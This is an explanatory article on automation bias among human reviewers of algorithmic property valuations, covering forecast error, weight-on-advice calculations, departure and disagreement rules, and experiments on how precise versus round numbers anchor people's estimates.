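# Automation bias in human review of algorithmic valuations: precise numbers, deviation thresholds and written justification

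## How a machine's valuation reaches a human reviewer

An algorithmic valuation is a monetary figure that a computer model produces from data. Mortgage lenders use models to value houses, banks use them to propose credit limits, and some funds use them to price the assets they hold. In many of these settings, a person checks the model's figure, and may change it, before anyone acts on it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its reliability warrants and to discount contrary information. What reviewers see, and when they see it, has a good deal of influence on whether they show this bias, whether a very exact-looking figure makes it worse, and whether the usual safeguards correct it. Those safeguards require extra steps or written reasons when two figures lie far apart.

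The main case is the automated valuation model (AVM), a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a property's market value. *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models* (Brown and Engler, 2023) traces statistical land valuation back to at least 1922 and counts roughly two dozen firms that supply AVMs to American lenders. The European AVM Alliance's *EAA Glossary* defines an AVM strictly, as a model that runs without any human intervention once someone has started it. *Automated valuation models (AVMs)* (2022), published by RICS, the professional body for surveyors, describes a wider range of uses in practice, from full automation to a valuer who consults the model as one input among several. Hybrids fall between the two, with a valuer amending the model's output from a desk or after driving past the house. The same paper mentions funds that value their property with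 an internal AVM and have an outside valuer review the result.

### From data to a figure

The provider starts with ownership records, tax assessments, earlier mortgages, listings and the past sale prices of other homes, which are the most important data according to Brown and Engler. The traditional design is a hedonic model, which treats a house as a bundle of characteristics and estimates from past sales what the market pays for each. A linear regression does this with one coefficient per characteristic. Newer AVMs use random forests, boosted trees or neural networks, which can pick up less regular patterns. Other designs adjust the prices of a few comparable sales, as an appraiser would, or project the house's own price history forward. A lender can also buy a "cascade", which runs several models and selects an estimate with higher statistical confidence.

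The model produces a point estimate, a single number that will almost always differ from the eventual sale price. The standard measure of the likely difference is the forecast standard deviation, the typical size of the model's error as a percentage of value. To calculate it, the provider runs the model on homes whose sale prices it has not used and measures the spread of the percentage errors. Gordon, then director of collateral modeling at the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac, explained in *Metrics Matter* (2005) that if the forecast standard deviation is 10%, about 68% of sale prices should fall within 10% of the model's values, and about 95% within 20%. A lender can test this itself by counting how many sale prices fall within those ranges.

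Many providers also report a confidence score, but they have calculated it in different ways. When Gordon wrote, Freddie Mac's model gave "high" confidence to estimates with a forecast standard deviation of 13% or less and "low" to those above 20%. Other vendors based their scores on factors such as the number of nearby properties in the calculation, which need not track error. MISMO, the standards body for American real estate finance, set out a single method in its *Automated Valuation Model Common Confidence Score Standard and Guidance* (2025) and gave the standard final status in April 2026, after several large providers had adopted it (MISMO, 2026).

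The example from here on is an invented house that a model values at $487,350, with a forecast standard deviation of 8%, or about $39,000. If that error estimate is right, the house has roughly a two-in-three chance of selling for between $448,000 and $526,000. Under Freddie Mac's old bands, this counts as a high-confidence valuation.

The last $350 of $487,350 is less than a hundredth of the typical error. Even rounding to $490,000 would move the estimate by only $2,650, about 7% of that error. Precision is how finely someone states a number, and accuracy is how close the number is to the truth. $487,350 is more precise than $490,000, but the two are almost equally accurate. The extra digits come from the arithmetic, and a model with a forecast standard deviation of 25% would print just as many.

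### What the reviewer sees and can change

Reviewers usually play a small part at the data stage. Some products involve a person early, such as the interactive version of ICE's *Automated Valuation Models*, which lets real estate professionals apply their knowledge of the house and nearby comparable sales. RICS would like every AVM to show which comparables it used, how it weighted them and which characteristics drove the value. A reviewer with that information could spot a wrong floor area or an odd comparable. But Brown and Engler note that providers often reveal little about their exact algorithms, and a reviewer cannot alter the model itself.

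MLS Now's *Realist Automated Value Model (AVM)* describes a screen that shows the estimated value, a value range, a confidence score and the forecast standard deviation. To earn the European AVM Alliance's quality label, a model must give each property its own accuracy measure that can be converted into a forecast standard deviation. The reviewer may still not see the error estimate, because a lender that feeds the output into its own software can pass on only the value. The reviewer would then see the $487,350 valuation without the $39,000 error estimate.

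The reviewer can add knowledge of the house. AVMs typically do not account for a property's condition or unusual features, as RICS's *AVMs* points out, but an inspection or photographs can reveal both. This is the best reason to have a reviewer, though the advantage is easily lost. RICS's 2022 paper warns that desk-based valuers in a central office may lack local knowledge, and it asks how much care one professional can take when signing off many valuations in a short time.

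Last, the reviewer accepts the model's number, adjusts it, or replaces it with a different one. Adjusting or replacing it is an override. Under professional standards, accepting the number is also a judgment. According to RICS's *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025), an AVM output does not comply with the organization's valuation standards if no valuer has applied professional judgment to it, and valuers should be alert to the implications of accepting an output as well as of modifying one.

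### Two kinds of error, and the pull of a number

The term automation bias came from aviation research and now appears in the EU's AI Act. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that the Act names no other psychological bias. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong machine advice despite other evidence, or without checking it. For example, a reviewer sees photographs of fire damage and still signs off a machine's valuation of $487,350. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer never opens the photographs because the system raised no warning.

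In an early experiment, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had only the instruments missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Although the aid caused new errors, the students who had it still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 compared with 84 for those without it.

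Anchoring is a separate effect that works in the same direction. A number people have already seen pulls their later numerical judgments toward it, even if they don't trust its source. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, describes the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

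A valuation model carries information about house prices, whereas a wheel of fortune carries none about the United Nations. Collins argues that this makes "bias" the wrong word for much of what researchers call bias. If a person has good reason to think a model accurate, moving toward its figure is sensible, even when the figure turns out to be wrong. That seems right, and it means that a test for bias has to compare how far the reviewer moved with how far the reviewer should have moved, rather than measure only how close the reviewer ended up to the model.

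### Weight on advice

Psychologists measure the first of these with the weight on advice, the share of the distance between a person's own first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a reviewer first puts the illustrative house at $460,000, then sees the model's $487,350, and settles on $475,000. The reviewer has moved $15,000 out of a possible $27,350, so the weight is 0.55. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means the reviewer adopted its figure.

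*Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), describes problems with this measure. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. It falls below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and rises above 1 when someone overshoots it. Researchers often clip such values to the 0–1 range, which can hide part of the effect. The measure can also give extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. A reviewer who starts at $487,000 and ends at $485,000 has hardly changed position, but the formula returns −5.7.

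If the reviewer's errors and the model's are independent and neither runs systematically high or low, the weight on the model's valuation that minimizes expected squared error is the reviewer's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. With the 8% model, a reviewer whose typical error is 12% should give it a weight of 144 / (144 + 64), or about 0.69. For a reviewer who knows the street well and is typically out by 5%, the weight is 0.28. Equal accuracy gives 0.5, the benchmark that Rosbach and colleagues cite for well-intentioned, independent advice. The independence assumption is doubtful for houses, since a valuer and a model may well rely on the same recent sales. Still, a weight of 0.55 is too low for the first reviewer and too high for the second.

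People can rely on a machine too much or too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the older terms "misuse" for the first and "disuse" for the second. Collins thinks disuse is more common in statistical tasks, where people tend to adjust a good model's output too much.

A low override rate doesn't show how carefully reviewers checked the valuations. If reviewers at a lender change three valuations in every hundred, they may have checked all hundred and found the model accurate, or they may have opened only three files. A high rate doesn't show careful review either, because the changes may make the valuations worse. To judge the review, someone has to compare the figures with later sale prices or with the valuations reviewers would have given without seeing the model's.

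### Departure rules and disagreement rules

That last comparison needs a blind estimate, a value the reviewer records before seeing the model's figure, because the formula for the weight on advice includes it. A reviewer who opens a file and finds the model's figure of $487,350 at the top of the page never forms a blind estimate, so the weight cannot be calculated.

The same point separates two similar-looking kinds of safeguard. Both use a deviation threshold, the size of gap between two figures at which a further step becomes mandatory, such as a second review or a written justification (a recorded reason for the decision). Any rule that imposes a duty when such a condition is met is an override trigger. The two kinds differ in which figures they compare. The names used for them below are not standard terms.

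A departure rule compares the reviewer's final figure with the model's. Suppose a lender requires a written reason whenever the two differ by more than 5% of the model's value. A reviewer who thinks the illustrative house is worth $450,000, which is 7.7% below the model's figure, must write one. The same reviewer can instead enter $465,000, which is 4.6% below, and write nothing. The rule adds work to disagreeing with the model, while accepting its $487,350 takes no effort. It also never requires a reason when a reviewer adopts the model's figure and that figure is wrong, which is the error that automation bias produces.

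A disagreement rule compares the model's figure with the reviewer's blind estimate. Here the reviewer records $450,000 before the system reveals the model's figure of $487,350. The 7.7% gap sends the file to a second valuer, even if the reviewer then moves toward the model's figure. If the model has missed the fire damage and the reviewer has not, the gap exposes the model's error. It may equally expose a mistake by the reviewer.

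A disagreement rule requires extra labor, because somebody has to value the house without the model's help. It also depends on that estimate being blind, but online platforms publish AVM estimates that anyone can look up. Even a valuer who has not seen the model's figure may know the price that the buyer and seller have already agreed. Brown and Engler cite several analyses in which 30% of appraisals exactly matched the contract price when the appraiser knew it.

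## Why a reviewer may stay too close to a machine's figure

Whether a reviewer relies too heavily on a model depends on how much weight the model deserves. The best weight from the previous section follows from a short calculation. Suppose the reviewer moves a share w of the way from a blind estimate toward the model's figure. With independent errors and no systematic bias on either side, the expected squared error of the final figure is

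(1 − w)² σh² + w² σm²

where σh is the reviewer's typical error and σm is the model's. A small w leaves most of the reviewer's error in the result, and a large w lets in most of the model's. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w* = σh² / (σh² + σm²)

If the model's typical error is 8% and the reviewer's is 6%, the best weight to give the model's figure is 36 / (36 + 64), or 0.36. The final figure then has a typical error of 4.8%, which is lower than that of either the reviewer or the model alone.

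A reviewer who gives the model a weight of 0.6 instead has a typical error of 5.4%. By the formula this is over-reliance, but the error is still smaller than the 6% the reviewer would have without the model. Any weight below 0.72, twice the best one, gives a smaller error than working alone. A lender that compared average errors with and without the model could easily conclude that this reviewer was using it well.

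The result is worse if the reviewer and the model share some of their errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model drops to 0.23, and a reviewer who gives it a weight of 0.6 has a typical error of about 6.3%, which is larger than if the reviewer had never seen the model's figure.

### Why the harm falls on a few files

Suppose the house that the model values at $487,350 has had a fire and is worth $390,000, so the model's figure is 25% too high, and that the reviewer's blind estimate is exactly right. If the reviewer gives the model's figure a weight of 0.36, they sign off about $425,000, which is 9% too high. With a weight of 0.6, they sign off about $448,000, which is 15% too high.

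The heavier weight often helps on an ordinary file. With the 6% reviewer and the 8% model, giving the model a weight of 0.6 rather than 0.36 lowers the expected squared error whenever the model is within about 6.2 points of the truth. That covers about 56% of files if the model's errors follow a bell curve. The heavier weight does worse beyond 6.2 points, and its disadvantage grows with the square of the model's error. Errors of 25 points or more would occur in about one file in 560 on a bell curve, and more often if the distribution has heavier tails.

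Over-reliance is hard to see in a sample of typical files because most of the damage occurs in the rare cases where the model is badly wrong. Those cases are the reason for paying a reviewer.

A weight of 0.36 is also wrong for the burned house, because the 8% error is an average over many houses and a reviewer who has seen the photographs knows that the model is missing something important about this one. The reviewer should give the model's figure a weight close to zero or subtract the cost of the damage from it. Psychologists and economists have offered several explanations of why a reviewer might fail to do either. These explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions.

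### What the extra digits may do

One explanation is that people think in smaller units when they start from a precise number than when they start from a rounded one. Janiszewski and Uy proposed it in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008), after five studies in which people moved less from precise numbers than from rounded ones. If people adjust by taking a series of steps along a mental scale, the same number of smaller steps produces a smaller adjustment. A reviewer who takes five steps of $1,000 down from $487,350 stops at $482,350. Starting from $490,000, the reviewer might take steps of $5,000, and five of them would lead to $465,000.

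One explanation is that people start from the number in front of them and stop adjusting too soon. Lee (2021) applies this idea to list prices, which bias even experienced realtors' estimates of a house's value. Epley and Gilovich proposed that people test whether the current value is plausible, move it if it isn't, and test again. Since plausible values form a range around the truth, people stop at the edge of the range closest to the starting number.

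There is some reason to doubt that people step through values like this. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if they do, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to the starting number. Four preregistered studies with 898 participants found no such effect. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was half or double the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km higher after the high hints than after the low ones, but a time limit did not significantly increase the gap. The test was imperfect because people with the time limit worked about twice as fast but did not report feeling more hurried.

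A version of the scale account could hold even if people don't adjust in steps. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven studies, with 5,279 participants, in which people avoided adjustments that felt too large, even when what made them feel large was plainly irrelevant. In one study, people were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum was 6 than when it was 15. A $27,000 change may feel more drastic to someone thinking in hundreds of dollars than to someone thinking in tens of thousands. If so, a review screen that caps changes at 10% could also discourage an 8% change by making it look extreme.

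The other explanation for the effect of precise numbers is social. People often give exact numbers when they know something exactly, so a listener may take precision as a sign of confidence or competence. This inference can be reasonable when a person gives the number, but it fails with a valuation model because an inaccurate model prints as many digits as an accurate one.

On this account, the reviewer combines the two estimates sensibly but misjudges the model's accuracy. Someone with a typical error of 6% who gives the model a weight of 0.6 acts as if the model's error were 4.9%. Telling reviewers that the last digits come from the arithmetic, or printing the $39,000 error beside the value, should then make them rely less on the $487,350 figure. If they stay close to the figure because of its fine scale, neither should make much difference as long as the precise figure stays on the screen.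 Experimenters have used contrasts of this kind to test the two explanations.

### Saved effort

Checking a valuation takes much longer than copying the model's figure. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, presents anchoring as a sensible way to save mental effort, in which people stop adjusting when a better answer is no longer worth the effort. According to Röseler and colleagues, later work by Lieder's group showed that people rely more on a given number when they have more to lose by taking time, although the task differed considerably from the usual anchoring experiments.

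The same reasoning can explain why a reviewer never opens the file. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a decision-maker who receives an algorithm's advice, can pay to open a review, and shares the losses from mistakes with the algorithm's provider. Because opening a review has a startup cost, the advice helps determine whether the decision-maker opens one at all.

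A reviewer may skip a worthwhile check even when the machine's number hasn't misled them. Suppose that looking at the photographs costs a reviewer $15 of time and prevents a $40,000 loss in one file out of 500. The check is worth $80 per file to the lender. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of any loss, it is worth only $8 to the reviewer, who skips it.

If reviewers stay close to the model's figure mainly to save effort, they should rely on it more when they are busy and less when they are paid to be accurate. The evidence for this is weak. Röseler and colleagues' null result on time counts against it, and Simmons, in *Do People Adjust From Provided Anchors?*, notes that rewards for accuracy often fail to move people further from a given number, perhaps because extra thought helps little when they cannot tell whether the number is too high or too low. A reviewer looking at fire damage can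 tell, so effort may matter more for deciding to open the photographs than for adjusting the figure afterwards.

### The same weight for every house

A reviewer could also give the model about the right weight on average and still get the important files wrong. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) describes a habit called naive advice weighting, in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they have information that the algorithm lacks.

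A reviewer might always give equal weight to the model's figure and their own blind estimate. Say the model values two houses at $487,350 each. The reviewer has no special information about the first house and roughly estimates its value at $460,000. Photographs of the second show fire damage that lowers its value by $90,000, and the reviewer estimates $400,000. The reviewer then signs off about $473,700 for the first house and $443,700 for the second. The first figure departs from the model's for no good reason, and the second reflects less than half of the damage. A better method is to start from the model's figure and change it only for facts the model lacks, which gives $487,350 for the first house and $397,350 for the second.

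Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea online by having participants predict demand for 20 products after showing them an algorithm's predictions. They confirmed the bias toward a constant weight and found that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, they showed participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked. This helped people judge when to deviate and cut error by 25%. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and toward using private information only to decide on deviations, which cut error by 34%. These effect sizes may not carry over from demand forecasting to house values, but a reviewer who has photographs that the model lacks is in a similar position.

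Unlike the other accounts, this one predicts too little reliance as well as too much. In an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described fact-checkers who saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the system was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, so they must have given its estimate too little weight.

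The weight people give to a machine's advice is probably not completely fixed. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) had participants choose a pension portfolio, see a recommendation from an AI model, and revise their choice. Those whose own portfolio offered a worse return for its risk than the recommended one gave the advice a weight 0.131 higher than other participants did, so they responded at least a little to the weakness of their first answer. The skill a property reviewer needs most is a different one, recognizing when they know something the machine does not.

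### Protection from blame

The explanations so far concern how a reviewer forms a belief about the value. A reviewer might also correctly believe that the model's figure is too high and sign it off anyway because that is safer for the reviewer.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give this idea a mathematical form. A person has private evidence, sees a recommendation, and chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a mortgage reviewer, the risky action might be to accept the $487,350 valuation, and the safe one to reject it. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a good valuation costs the lender 1 unit of lost business (cI), and wrongly accepting a bad one costs 4 units (cII). The lender would want the reviewer to reject whenever the probability that the valuation is bad exceeds

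cI / (cI + cII) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a cost that only the reviewer feels, for a mistake made against the recommendation. If the model recommends acceptance and a wrong rejection costs the reviewer an extra 1 unit (ΔI), the reviewer rejects only when the probability exceeds

(cI + ΔI) / (cI + ΔI + cII) = 2 / 6 = 33%

Between 20% and 33%, the reviewer accepts valuations that the lender would want rejected. The reviewer has read the evidence correctly and used all the information in the recommendation, but accepts these valuations because of the consequences of overruling the model and turning out to be wrong.

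The paper proves that increasing the extra penalty never makes people follow the recommendation less and never benefits the organization. When the penalty is very large, people go against the model only if they are practically certain. The distortion tends to be worse when the evidence is noisy. In some cases the organization would do better to give no recommendation at all, which could never happen if people used the recommendation purely as information.

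The extra penalty has two sources, one institutional and one psychological. A bad outcome may set off an audit, and a hiring manager can defend a poor hire more easily if the algorithm had approved the candidate. The same mathematics applies if a person measures results against the recommended action and feels losses from that point more strongly than equal gains. When losses feel twice as strong, the threshold in the mortgage example rises from 20% to the same 33% as above, even if nobody blames the reviewer. The paper also cites Albright's study of Kentucky's courts, which found that recommendations changed how judges weigh risks in bail decisions.

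Reviewers may be blamed more for departing from the model's figure in one direction than in the other. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test faces less trouble than one who skips a test that an algorithm recommended. Similarly, a reviewer who goes above the model's figure on a loan that later fails may have more to explain than one who went below it. The blame account, unlike the scale account, gives reason to expect that reviewers will be more reluctant to depart from the model in the direction that could embarrass them, and that their private estimates will differ from the values they sign.

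A variant of the model covers rules that require a written reason for departing from the machine's figure. Under these rules, any departure takes effort, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. If writing the reason takes 0.5 units of effort, the reviewer in the mortgage example rejects the valuation only when the chance that it is wrong is above (1 + 0.5) / 5, or 30%. If the effort reached 4 units, the reviewer would accept even a valuation known to be wrong.

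The calculation, however, assumes that reviewers otherwise want what the lender wants. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that extra adherence can improve decisions when reviewers want something else. An appraiser who wants to please a broker, for example, may use any freedom to reach the contract price. Discouraging that appraiser from departing from the model's figure could be worthwhile, even though it also suppresses some honest disagreement.

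### Different causes, different remedies

Rounding $487,350 to $490,000 hardly changes the estimate, and it should help under both accounts of precision because it gives the reviewer a coarser scale and removes a misleading sign of accuracy. But a reviewer who wants to save time or avoid blame can copy $490,000 just as easily.

Some evidence suggests that professionals can do better with a less detailed output. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny loan applications. Those who learned only whether an AI score was above or below 50% made correct decisions 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the score itself, and 6 points more often than those who had no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the score. Cutoffs of 30% and 70% did not work as well, so the benefit depended on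 where the cutoff was as well as on removing detail. Rounding a house value to the nearest $10,000 removes detail without choosing such a cutoff. The participants also had no useful information that the AI lacked, so the experiment cannot show whether a coarser output helps reviewers use such information.

When reviewers copy the machine's figure to save effort, the natural remedy is a blind estimate, which they have to make before they see the figure. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two earlier studies in which people followed a recommendation more closely when they saw it at the start than when they first made a provisional judgment. The remedy still depends on real effort, since a hurried reviewer could enter a careless guess.

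If a reviewer habitually gives the model's figure a fixed weight, making a blind estimate might even encourage the habit, because it supplies a second number to average with the model's. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, it helped participants to know which features the algorithm used and to change its prediction only for information the algorithm lacked. A property reviewer would need a list of the features the model uses, and would then adjust in full for anything missing from it, such as fire damage.

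If blame is the cause, the lender has to change what it holds reviewers responsible for. It could stop penalizing them specifically for errors they make when overruling the model, or it could also penalize wrong acceptances in proportion to their cost. In the mortgage example, if the penalty for wrongly rejecting the model's figure is 1 unit, the penalty for wrongly accepting it must be 4 units to bring the threshold back to 20%. Matching penalties to the lender's costs would help less with a reviewer whose reluctance comes from loss aversion, because the reviewer would still feel that aversion.

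McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding the recommendation when the machine is unsure, which works for either source of reluctance. They show that if withholding it places no extra burden on the reviewer, some policy of this kind does at least as well as the better of human and machine working alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) later applied the approach to a simulated hiring task online, where the algorithm could give no recommendation. A lender could similarly hide any valuation with a forecast standard deviation above 20% and ask the reviewer to value the house without it. This would not help with the burned house, because the model's 8% error estimate doesn't reflect the damage and falls below the threshold.

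## Laboratory experiments on precise and round numbers

If the extra digits in a figure like $487,350 keep reviewers closer to the model's valuation, rounding it to $490,000 would be a simple safeguard. Psychologists have tested the effect of extra digits dozens of times, mostly with sellers' prices. The early experiments found strong and consistent effects, but some later, larger ones found little or no effect. People may also respond differently to a model's estimate than to a seller's price.

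### The first studies and a replication

Janiszewski and Uy proposed that precise numbers make people think in smaller units. They asked participants to imagine buying a plasma television and to guess what it had cost the retailer. Participants who saw a price of $4,988 made guesses closer to that price than those who saw $5,000 did, as Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) recount in *Precision in a Seller's Market*.

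The samples were small. *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018), a post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, reports 43 students in the first study, or about 14 for each version of the number, and 85 participants in the second. Its test statistics imply that precision explained about 35% of the variation in answers in the first study and 22% in the second, which are very large effects for such a slight change in a price. In another study, with 45 people, participants who received information that made the round number more credible still moved further from it than others moved from a precise number. This counts against the idea that precise numbers work only because people assume they are based on better information.

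The most specific test of the scale account varied how far people wanted to move from the price. Some participants read that the television's true cost was only slightly below the price, and others had no hint. Under the scale account, people without the hint should take more steps away from the price, and because each step is smaller on a fine scale, the gap between the precise and round groups should widen. With 59 participants, the gap was roughly twice as large without the hint. A second version with 149 participants gave a result just inside the usual cutoff for statistical significance (p = 0.047).

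Chandler later repeated this experiment from *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* with 120 people, and an online atlas of replications lists the repeat as successful. People again moved less from precise numbers, but the gap showed no sign of widening when the hint was absent, so the repeat did not reproduce the evidence that a mental scale causes the effect. Replication Index calls the recorded success a coding mistake, because the widening gap was the original experiment's key finding. A lender deciding whether to round its figures cares more about the basic effect, which reappeared but explained only about 5% of the variation.

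### Precision as a sign of confidence

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested the social explanation without bargaining. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes their two experiments. In one, volunteers read other people's answers to geography questions and rated someone who answered "20.85 miles" as more confident than someone who answered "21 miles". In the other, volunteers played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right* and could use suggestions from an audience. They preferred advisers who gave figures like $63 to those who gave figures like $60.

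The game is closer to a reviewer's task than haggling is, because the players wanted the right price and had advice to help them find it. But the advisers were people, who can choose how precise a number to give, and that choice may reveal something about what they know.

*When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) extended the idea to machines, proposing that the precision of an AI's numbers affects how consumers respond to its recommendations by affecting their trust. If the same holds for a valuation model, a reviewer might trust $487,350 more than $490,000 for no good reason. However, accepting a recommendation differs from correcting an estimate, and a shopper's acceptance of an AI's advice does not show how far a less precise figure would have moved them.

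### Professionals and too many digits

Most participants in the early experiments were amateurs. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments with 1,320 participants, many of whom negotiated prices for a living.

The experiment closest to property review involved 223 estate agents, with an average of 17 years in the job, and 230 people from other occupations. Everyone studied the same house listing, with photographs and floor plans, and then stated a counteroffer and the highest price they would pay. Only the asking price varied, from two precise digits (€980,000) to as many as eight (such as €978,781.63). Half of the precise prices were slightly above €980,000 and half slightly below, so the groups differed in precision but hardly at all in price.

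For the novices, each extra digit added about €30,000 to the highest price they would pay. The line fitted to their answers rises from about €602,000 at two digits to €779,000 at eight. The curve fitted to the agents' answers rises from €641,000 at two digits to €724,000 at about five, then falls to €616,000 at eight. In a second experiment, jewelers and goldsmiths priced a diamond necklace, and their answers followed a similar curve, again peaking at about five digits.

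The model's figure of $487,350 has five precise digits, and $490,000 has two. When the asking price had five precise digits instead of two, the estate agents' own highest price was about a quarter closer to it.

Loschelder and colleagues then checked whether the professionals had just found it odd to see cents in the price of a house. They asked 150 other agents to imagine buying a chemical plant priced at €26,000,000, €25,750,000 or €25,748,637. The agents offered most in response to €25,750,000, so cents were not the cause of the earlier result. Only 83 of the 142 agents analysed stated a highest price, but all 142 made counteroffers, which followed the same pattern.

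The remaining experiments tested whether giving reasons for a very precise number could restore its influence. Car salespeople and mechanics considered a used car priced at about €28,000, and recruiters considered a job candidate who asked for about €48,000. Some participants who saw a very precise figure also read an explanation of it. For example, the car's seller had adjusted an expert's appraisal to account for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. The table shows the highest price that participants would pay, on average.

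| Participants and item | Round figure | Moderately precise | Very precise | Very precise, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents, chemical plant | €19.64m | €21.95m | €19.85m | – |
| Car salespeople, used car | €22,447 | €23,931 | €20,929 | €23,350 |
| Mechanics, used car | €21,875 | €23,285 | €23,586 | €24,222 |
| Recruiters, starting salary | €41,700 | €43,393 | €42,016 | €43,325 |

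The mechanics knew about cars but rarely negotiated sales, and they responded to precision much as the novices had. The salespeople and recruiters reacted negatively to a very precise figure unless it came with reasons.

Loschelder and colleagues conclude that people judge the competence of whoever states the number. Amateurs take extra digits as a sign that the seller has done the research, while experienced negotiators take too many as a sign that the seller doesn't understand negotiation. Participants' ratings of the seller's competence statistically accounted for the effect of precision in all five experiments. The precision of their own counteroffers, a rough measure of the mental scale, did not account for it.

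The competence ratings in the house experiment are weaker evidence than they look because one of the four statements behind them was "The seller proposed a fair price", and anyone willing to pay more for the house would probably agree with it. A link between the ratings and the price therefore can't show which came first. The experiments with reasons are better evidence because the researchers controlled who saw the reasons. Even so, an inspection by a licensed dealer may justify a higher price for a car, whatever the buyer thinks of the seller. The recruiters' experiment partly deals with this problem by supplying reasons at every level of precision. The reasons added about €700 to the average response to a round request and about €1,300 to the response to a very precise one, but they lowered the response to a moderately precise one. Overall, the evidence that the effect of reasons depended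 on precision fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.079).

The contrast between professionals and amateurs was clear when Loschelder and colleagues pooled the results of all five experiments, but it is less certain in any single one. In both the house and the necklace experiments, the difference in curvature between the two groups was only marginally significant.

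A larger, preregistered study of 400 estate agents, *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* (Frech and colleagues, 2019), supports the main finding. Some agents negotiated over a house and others over a motor yacht, which they had no special knowledge of pricing. In both cases, making the asking price more precise increased its influence up to a point, beyond which more precision reduced it. Perceived competence again seemed to explain the result.

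The agents' resistance to very precise prices seems to have come from their experience of people who quote prices. If it had come from knowing what houses were worth, it should have been weaker for the yacht. A property reviewer who knows values well but has little experience of bargaining might react more like the mechanics.

### When buyers bid above the price

If precise numbers make people adjust less, they should do so whether people are adjusting up or down. Most experiments cannot show this because the participants are buyers trying to pay less than the asking price, so staying closer to that price also means offering more. Leib and colleagues separated the two by telling some participants that buyers in their area usually offered more than the asking price.

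The analysis covered 1,809 people recruited online, who each made offers on apartments priced at about $150,000, $250,000 and $350,000. Some saw those round prices, and others saw prices $200 higher or lower. When buyers usually bid below the asking price, the average offer was about $209,000 for round prices and $217,000 for precise ones. When buyers usually bid above it, round prices led to higher offers, averaging about $257,000 compared with between $251,000 and $253,000 for precise ones. Across both markets, offers were about $30,100 away from round prices and $22,900 away from precise ones. Precise prices reduced the gap by about a quarter, much as they had among the estate agents.

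This fits the scale account, but also the competence account, because a buyer who thinks the seller is well informed has a reason to stay near the asking price whether the bidding is going up or down. The experiment does rule out the simpler idea that precise prices make people pay more.

Leib and colleagues favor the scale account because people who saw precise prices also made more precise offers, and more precise offers were closer to the asking price. Offer precision statistically accounted for about $5,100 of the $7,200 difference in movement. But the size of the discount a buyer wants could instead determine how precise the offer is. Taking a little off $249,800 requires an exact figure, whereas a buyer who wants a large discount can offer $220,000. Loschelder and colleagues also measured offer precision and found that it explained none of the effect, so the cause remains disputed.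 In later work that Leib and colleagues cite, people reported adjusting in smaller steps when the asking price was precise, which supports a mental scale more directly.

Leib and colleagues also examined 8,278 property listings from Amsterdam in 2017, when about 71% of the homes sold for more than the asking price. Their main analysis used 5,705 of those homes and controlled for asking price, size, location and other characteristics. Each extra zero at the end of the asking price was associated with a 0.6% higher selling price, or about €2,100. For homes that sold below the asking price, the association was negative but close to zero.

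The Amsterdam result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence of causation. Local agents had begun to call asking prices "minimum prices", and a seller who sets a low price to start a bidding war may prefer a round one. Round prices would then be associated with overbidding even if they had no effect on buyers. A selling price in a bidding war also results from competition among several bidders rather than one person's adjustment from the asking price.

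Round asking prices have a much smaller effect in sales records from markets where buyers usually bid down than in experiments. Leib and colleagues cite a study in which each extra zero lowered the selling price by 0.17% on Long Island and 0.09% in South Florida, so two extra zeros would lower it by roughly 0.2% to 0.3%. In their own experiment, two extra zeros on a $250,000 apartment lowered the average offer by more than $7,000, or about 3% of the asking price. Some of this difference is expected because an opening offer leaves room for bargaining, but a lender should not use the laboratory figure as a forecast.

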